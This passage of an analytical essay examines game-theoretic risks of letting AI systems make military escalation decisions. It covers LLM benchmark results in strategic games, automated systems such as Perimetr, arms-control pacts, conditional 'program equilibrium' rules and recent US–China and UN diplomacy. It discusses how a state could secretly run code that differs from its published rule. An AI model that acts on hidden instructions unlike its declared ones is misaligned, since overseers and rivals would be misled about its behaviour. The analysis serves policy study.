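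This benchmark had no opponent, so it can't show how one state's rule changes another's behaviour. It does show that a model may correspond only loosely to any single value of t. If a model answers the same question differently on different runs, a rival state can at best learn its average behaviour. If its answers also depend on the country's name and on a few added sentences, the rival would need to test it with the state's actual instructions, which armed forces are unlikely to share.

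*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on standard games. Its 1,535 scenarios present AI risks from a catalogue as prisoner's dilemmas, games of chicken, stag hunts and three other games. Each model read a description of the scenario and chose one side's action. On average, the models chose the action that maximised the two sides' combined payoff in 77% of the games of chicken, 57% of the stag hunts and 47% of the prisoner's dilemmas.

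The models differed widely around these averages. In prisoner's dilemmas, Claude 4.5 Opus cooperated 98% of the time and Grok 4.1 Fast 2% of the time. Suppose one state let Claude 4.5 Opus decide whether to move missiles to a border, and its rival let Grok 4.1 Fast decide. With the payoffs used earlier, the first state would almost always get 0 and its rival 4. A government choosing between the two models would in effect be setting t, perhaps without knowing it. It might also change t by upgrading, since GPT-4o cooperated 79% of the time, the later GPT-5.1 44% and GPT-5.2 59%.

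One scenario in the benchmark resembles the delegation stage. A defence minister must decide whether to accept verifiable limits on autonomous strike drones while a rival makes the same choice. Grok 4.1 Fast chose to accelerate deployment and Claude 4.5 Opus chose the limits. But the scenario's premise is that a race leaves both sides worse off, so it can't test whether automation has that effect. GPT-5.1 wrote and screened the scenarios and was also one of the models tested.

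None of these studies had human players choose a model or write its instructions while a rival did the same, which a test of the mutual loss would require. Developers have also released newer models since these tests, and the figures for GPT-4o and its successors show that a new version can score higher or lower than the one before.

### Systems already in service

The best-known automated response to an attack is Perimetr, a Soviet system that Russia inherited and that Western writers often call the Dead Hand. The journalist David Hoffman described it in his 2009 book *The Dead Hand*. Soviet designers considered a fully automatic version, but the one that went on duty in 1985 leaves the last step to a few officers in a deep bunker. They can launch command rockets, which broadcast firing orders to the remaining missiles, if the leadership has switched the system on in a crisis, sensors detect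 nuclear explosions on the country's territory, and contact with the leadership has failed. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimetr was still on duty.

Perimetr differs from the tough rules in the model in two ways. The Soviet Union kept it secret, and Western readers learned how it worked only in the 1990s, so until then it couldn't have made a rival back off. It also applies only after an attack. Valery Yarynich, an officer who worked on the system, argued that it gave leaders a reason to wait when a warning was uncertain, because they knew that retaliation would follow even if they were killed. On his account, the system made the state less inclined to strike first even as it strengthened its commitment to retaliate.

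Seven of the nine nuclear powers, all but Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that humans will stay in control of nuclear use, according to Jensen and colleagues. A 2022 North Korean law provides for an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an attack endangers the country's system of command. This is the closest public example of the kind of rule the model describes, but nobody outside the country knows whether any system exists to carry it out. South Korea has published plans to strike the North's leadership in response to nuclear use, but these leave the decision to people.

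Automated defences are much more common. The US Navy's Phalanx gun can detect, track and fire at an incoming missile without a human order for each shot, and Russian and Chinese warships carry guns with similar automatic modes, so two rival ships could meet with automated responses on both sides. But these guns fire at weapons that are about to hit, and a crew with enough time would do the same. They act like mirror rules, which states adopt for speed rather than to make a rival retreat.

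There is no public evidence that any two rival states have both automated the decision to escalate in a crisis, so there is no known historical case in which to check whether doing so left both worse off. A state could have automated this decision in secret, though.

Surveys offer indirect evidence on whether rivals would believe such a system. Payne cites experiments that support Schwartz and Horowitz's argument about the credibility of automated threats, including some of their own. The model requires a rival that both believes the rule and backs off, and the tournament shows that AI models may believe the rule without backing off.

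### Weapons that change what war is worth

The closest formal military work concerns a different effect of automation. RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), a doctoral dissertation submitted in 2023, uses a game-theoretic model in which major powers confront each other over a third country. It finds that autonomous weapons may make war more likely by improving the prospects of success, reducing the economic costs of fighting or increasing its political benefits. None of these effects is certain, but each would slightly strengthen the incentive for US competitors to use force against the third country.

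In this account, the weapons change the crisis game's payoffs, whereas delegation changes who acts on them. A real system could do both at once, and the pressure example suggests how the effects combine. Suppose autonomous weapons reduce each state's loss from war, L, from 0.5 to 0. The chance of war then rises from 33% to 67% with mirror rules, and from 60% to 80% with the best tough rules. The smaller loss therefore makes war more likely in both cases, but it reduces the extra risk from mutual toughness from 27 percentage points to 13.

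The dissertation advises the United States to develop technology that improves its chances of success and lowers the cost of mobilising, rather than technology that lowers the cost of fighting. This would make its commitment to defend the third country more credible and so deter an attack. The advice is for one side only, and a competitor that improved its own chances of success in the same way would also have more reason to attack, by the first of the dissertation's three routes.

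The political benefits of fighting are harder to measure. The dissertation also examined Russian public support for a military intervention in a hypothetical scenario. Robotic technology made no significant difference to that support, and moral arguments had the most influence.

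## What could two states do to avoid the loss?

The remedy depends on how the rivals react to each other. If they match each other's escalation, one state can adopt a milder rule alone without ending up worse off. In the pressure example, a state that did this would be worse off, so something has to restrain both states at once.

### A pact on toughness

The simplest pact would require both rules to have t = 0. Each state would then get 0.111 instead of 0.080, but either could get 0.125 by toughening its own rule while the other kept to the pact.

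The states could do better still by agreeing to use machines milder than they are themselves. With t = −0.25 on both sides, each machine presses at 1/4, the chance of war falls from 67% to 50%, and each state gets 0.125, the most that two matched states can both get. But either state could gain by breaking this pact, because its rival's machine is so mild. Its best toughness would be about 0.31. Its machine would then press at 0.625 and its rival's at only 0.0625, giving it a payoff of 0.195 and its rival 0.020.

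| Agreed toughness | Each state if both comply | State that openly breaks the pact | Its rival | State that breaks the pact in secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.111 | 0.125 | 0.0625 | no gain |
| −0.1 | 0.120 | 0.151 | 0.048 | 0.123 |
| −0.25 | 0.125 | 0.195 | 0.020 | 0.141 |

The last column shows the main difference between the pacts. When t is 0, a state gains nothing by secretly changing its code, because a tougher rule helps only if the rival's machine detects it and backs off. But a rival that can see the breach can also respond to it, and if it has time to rewrite its own rule before the crisis, the state that broke the pact gets at most 0.083.

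With t at −0.25, each machine presses at 1/4, although its state would rather press at 3/8. A state that secretly returns to a mirror rule gets 0.141, and ministers who could override the machine during a crisis would face the same temptation. The better agreement is therefore harder to keep, because a state gains more by breaking it and can do so unnoticed.

Expecting more crises makes both pacts easier to keep. Suppose that after any breach both states go back to a toughness of 1/5 for good. Under the pact at t = 0, a state that cheats gains 0.014 once and loses 0.031 in every later crisis, so it will comply if each crisis has at least a 31% chance of leading to another. The pact at −0.25 requires a chance of at least 61%, which perhaps few pairs of rivals reach.

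### What inspectors would have to check

An inspector can't read t directly from a rule, because t is the gap between the rule and the state's own interests. If a state would lose 0.5 from a war and sets t = 0.5, its machine responds to every level of pressure exactly as a mirror rule would for a state with nothing to lose from war. A government accused of toughness could always reply that it cares that much about the shoal. The pact would therefore have to limit the response itself, for example by barring a machine facing pressure x from pressing at more than (1 − x)/2.

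Inspectors would then need to know that the code they read is the code that will run in a crisis, and that no other instruction can replace it. Arms control has little experience with this. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) describe how inspectors under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty measured neutrons from warheads to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. They argue that such checks worked because they relied on physical measurements that experts on both sides could repeat, and that nothing comparable exists for AI systems. A short published formula would be easier to check than a neural network, but it could still be secretly replaced.

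It may be easier to limit what the machines can do. Suppose each state keeps most of its ships several days' sailing away, so that neither can press above 1/4. A mirror rule and a tougher rule then both press at the limit and each state gets 0.125, so being tougher makes no difference. Satellites can check this limit by counting ships in port, though they can't measure how closely a patrol passes its rival. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) study promises of this sort, where a breach is visible in how the game is played, including disarmament, a promise not to take certain actions.

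In chicken with rules that sometimes fail to bind, the large losses came from rising demands, so there the states could agree to cap their demands instead of their toughness. A cap on demands is also easier to check, because a demand has no effect unless the state announces it.

In the readiness game, where rivals match each other, each state gets −0.43 when the two choose their rules separately. If they agreed on t = −1, which means no readiness at all, each would get 0. A state that broke this pact would get 0.07 and leave its rival with −0.49, so a government would worry more about its rival breaking the pact than about being tempted to break it itself.

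### Rules that read each other

A pact needs somebody to punish a breach. A *conditional rule*, whose action depends on the rival's published rule, can do this by itself.

In the prisoner's dilemma where each state decides whether to move missiles up to the border, a fixed rule helped neither state, because the rival did better by moving its missiles whatever the rule was. Each state could instead publish a rule to hold its missiles back if the rival's published rule is identical to its own, and to move them up otherwise.

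If both states publish this rule, each machine compares the two texts, finds them identical and holds back, so each state gets 3. If A publishes anything else, B's machine finds a difference and moves its missiles, and A gets at most 1. Neither state can gain by changing its rule, so restraint is a Nash equilibrium of the delegation stage, though not of the crisis itself. A can rely on the published text without trusting B's intentions.

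*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) credits McAfee in 1984 and Rubinstein in 1998 with early discussions of programs like this. Moshe Tennenholtz defined *program equilibrium* in 2004 as a pair of programs that read each other, where neither owner wants to switch programs if the other doesn't. Fershtman, Judd and Ehud Kalai had made a related argument in 1991 about human agents whose contracts everyone can read.

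The general result covers far more than the prisoner's dilemma. As Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, summarise the work of Tennenholtz, of Kalai and colleagues in 2010 and of others, commitments like these can support any payoffs that the game allows, provided each player gets at least what it could guarantee itself. In the pressure example, two states could use such rules to reach this one:

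- If the rival's published rule is identical to this one, press at 1/4.
- Otherwise, act like a machine with t = 1/5.

If both states publish this rule, each gets 0.125. A state that publishes something else faces a tough machine and can get no more than 0.080. Breaking the softer pact brought 0.195 because the other state's rule stayed soft. A state also loses nothing by publishing the rule if its rival never joins in. Against a rival with t = 1/5, the rule brings 0.080, the most any rule could bring.

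The fallback has to be tough, even though neither state expects to use it. If the rule fell back on t = 0, a state could publish t = 1/4 and still get 0.125, so it would lose nothing by refusing to cooperate.

Conditional rules make restraint possible but don't guarantee it. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) notes that mutual defection is still an equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma when programs can read each other. Likewise, two tough rules are still an equilibrium of the pressure example. The general result allows almost any division, so conditional rules could also support pressures of 0.4 and 0.1, which give one state 0.2 and the other 0.05. Someone still has to decide which pair of rules the states will publish.

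Comparing program texts is also fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that if one side writes its program in C++ and the other in Python, the two will defect against each other even if the programs are otherwise equivalent. In a crisis, that mismatch could start a war. The paper instead constructs programs that can cooperate without being identical.

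*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes another way around the problem. With a small probability, say 5%, each state's machine holds its missiles back regardless of what the rival would do. Otherwise it simulates the rival's rule and copies the result. If both states use this rule, A simulates B, which simulates A, and so on, but each step has a 5% chance of ending the chain, which takes 20 steps on average. The last machine in the chain holds back and each earlier one copies the next, so both states hold back. If the rival instead always moves its missiles, A moves its own 95% of the time, and the rival gets 1.15 on average, compared with the 3 it would get if both held back.

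None of this helps a state that hides its rule, because its rival's machine has nothing to compare or simulate and so takes the fallback. Publishing one text and running another is worse, because a state that pretends to have the rule above can press at 3/8 against a rival at 1/4 and get 0.141. If both governments know this, neither will rely on the other's text until it can check what the other is running. But armed forces hide their code to conceal its weaknesses, and letting a rival check would expose them.

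### Instructions that both sides prefer

Even states that can read each other's rules may be unable to agree on an outcome. In the game of chicken, they could agree to toss a coin over who yields. But Sauerberg and Oesterheld observe that if each side expects to stand firm while the other yields, neither will see the coin toss as an improvement. Each also has a reason to claim that it expects to win, whatever it really believes.

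In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) look for agreements that don't depend on such expectations. A *Pareto improvement* is a change that leaves nobody worse off, and they call it safe if this is true no matter how the agents would have played.

In their example, geologists find oil in a desert between two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia. Each country appoints an agent who decides whether to demand the desert and whether to raise an army. A country with an army can invade one without, and the payoffs are then 5 for the invader and −5 for the victim, so by default both agents raise armies. If both then demand the desert, they fight a devastating war.

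Oesterheld and Conitzer propose that both countries tell their agents to leave the armies at home and to treat conflicting demands as if they were the war the armies would have fought. Aliceland's payoff comes first in the table.

| What the agents do | Payoffs with armies | Payoffs without armies |
|---|---|---|
| Both demand the desert | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only Aliceland demands it | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
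| Only Bobbesia demands it | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither demands it | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The agents face the same payoffs as before, so they should make the same choices. In three of the four cases nothing changes for the countries, and in the fourth they get an unarmed quarrel instead of a war. Neither country has to predict what the agents will do. If the agents played the symmetric equilibrium, each would demand the desert a quarter of the time, and each country's average payoff would rise from 0.75 to 1.

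The improvement depends on making the agents treat a minor clash as a serious one. In the game of chicken at the shoal, a collision gives each side −10. If the states send unarmed cutters instead of warships, a collision gives each side only −2. In the symmetric equilibrium, machines given the true payoffs then stand firm half the time, and each state gets −0.5, compared with −0.1 with warships. Machines instructed to act as if a collision still gave −10 stand firm 10% of the time, and each state gets −0.02. So a state can gain by giving its machine preferences that differ from its own, as in the original trap, but here the machine gives more weight to avoiding a collision than the state does.

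Each state's instruction has to depend on the other's, because if only Aliceland left its army at home, Bobbesia could invade. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore use a rule of the kind described above, in which an agent plays the unarmed game if the rival's instruction is analogous to its own and otherwise demands the desert with an army. States that hide their instructions can't use this remedy either. Oesterheld and Conitzer also mention a joint contract that takes effect only once every player has signed it, but two governments would have no court to enforce it.

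The argument also assumes that agents never choose an option that is worse in every case, and that they play two games with the same structure in the same way. In the journal version, Oesterheld and Conitzer add that the agents must have no conflicting aims. Software that computes a best response from a table of payoffs could meet these conditions. A language model as inconsistent as those Jensen and colleagues tested might not, since it could easily treat an unarmed clash differently from a war even when told to treat them alike.

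An agreement to make clashes less damaging is safe only if the states appoint the same agents they would have appointed without it. But a government that knows it will lose 2 in a clash instead of 10 has less to fear from appointing a stubborn agent. At the shoal, publishing "never yield" was worthwhile only if the chance that the rival would do the same was below 10%. Under the agreement, the limit rises to 50%. The states would therefore have to fix their choice of agents before they make the agreement, or at the same time.

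Plain chicken, with no harmless substitute for the collision, is more difficult. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that it may have a safe improvement if an outsider is willing to bet on it. Applied to the shoal, their scheme would work as follows:

- The machines choose "yield" or "stand firm" on paper only, and at sea the states always compromise.
- The states then settle in money, so that each ends up with what the machines' choices would have brought it. If one machine yields, its state pays the other 1.
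- If both stand firm, each state pays 10 to the outsider, so the machines have the same reason as before to avoid it.
- Beforehand, the states sell the outsider the right to those payments and split the price.

If the machines both stand firm 1% of the time, that right is worth 0.2. Each state receives 0.1, which raises its average from −0.1 to 0. The scheme could therefore work in principle, but it depends on states honouring a ruinous debt after losing nothing at sea, and it is hard to imagine a government doing so.

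*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) proposes a simpler approach called renegotiation. Each program works out what the two programs would do by default. If the result is bad for both, and both programs contain the renegotiation step, they switch to an outcome that is better for both. Two programs that "never yield" by default could then compromise instead of colliding. Choosing the compromise in advance brings back some of the original dispute, but less is at stake because both sides gain from any of the options.

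### How far governments have gone

Governments have discussed human control of military AI much more than how the AI should behave. In February 2026, the third summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), in La Coruña, Spain, produced a non-binding text that affirmed the need for human oversight, called for risk assessments and testing, and committed signatories to transparency about how they use AI in decisions (The Conversation, *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI*, 2026). Only 35 of the 85 countries there signed it (Hiebert, *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*). The United States, China, Russia and Israel refused, although the United States had signed the previous summit's text in 2024 and China had endorsed the first one in 2023.

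The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said that governments face a "prisoner's dilemma" because they have to restrain their own armed forces without giving an advantage to a less scrupulous enemy. That accurately describes the delegation stage in the pressure example, but not a crisis in which rivals match each other. Governments that assume every crisis is a prisoner's dilemma may pass up restraint that would not put them at a disadvantage.

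Transparency alone could also make things worse in the pressure example, because two states that began publishing their rules without limiting them would then have a reason to toughen them. Transparency helps when the states also limit their rules or make them conditional.

In late September 2026, after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the United States and China announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one says "super intelligence" where the Chinese one says AI. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue had begun. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes him as expecting the two sides to exchange methods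 for testing advanced models.

A channel of this kind could stop a state from mistaking an accident for an attack. It wouldn't reduce the loss in the pressure example, which involves no misunderstanding.

Donald Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This is the nearest the two governments have come to a shared limit on automated responses, but it is weak. No written statement released after the talks contains it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua, cited in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), quoted Xi as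 saying only that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control". Neither government has said how anyone would monitor the understanding or which operations count as major, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

Even a strict version wouldn't limit how tough a rule may be. A person with the power to cancel a rule might weaken the incentive to toughen it, but an officer who only carries out standing orders also counts as human involvement, and can be as tough as any software. The word "major" also leaves out steps like those in the pressure example, such as sending three more patrol ships to a shoal. The mutual loss comes from many small steps like these.

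A commission of experts that advised the REAIM process recommended in 2025 that no AI program should ever be able to authorise a nuclear strike. A binding agreement on this would ban the most extreme automated rule, but states could still make all their other automated rules as tough as they liked.

Talks at the United Nations have moved slowly as well. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons has 128 member states and decides by consensus. At its review conference in Geneva, which ended on 21 November 2026, around 100 countries wanted binding rules on autonomous weapons soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The members gave government experts two years to draw up an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. In News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons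 regulation* (2026), the UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, calls this a significant achievement and says that a binding treaty is still possible. The Red Cross, which called the conference a missed opportunity, wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people directly. A predictable machine that escalates too readily against ships could still comply with that ban.
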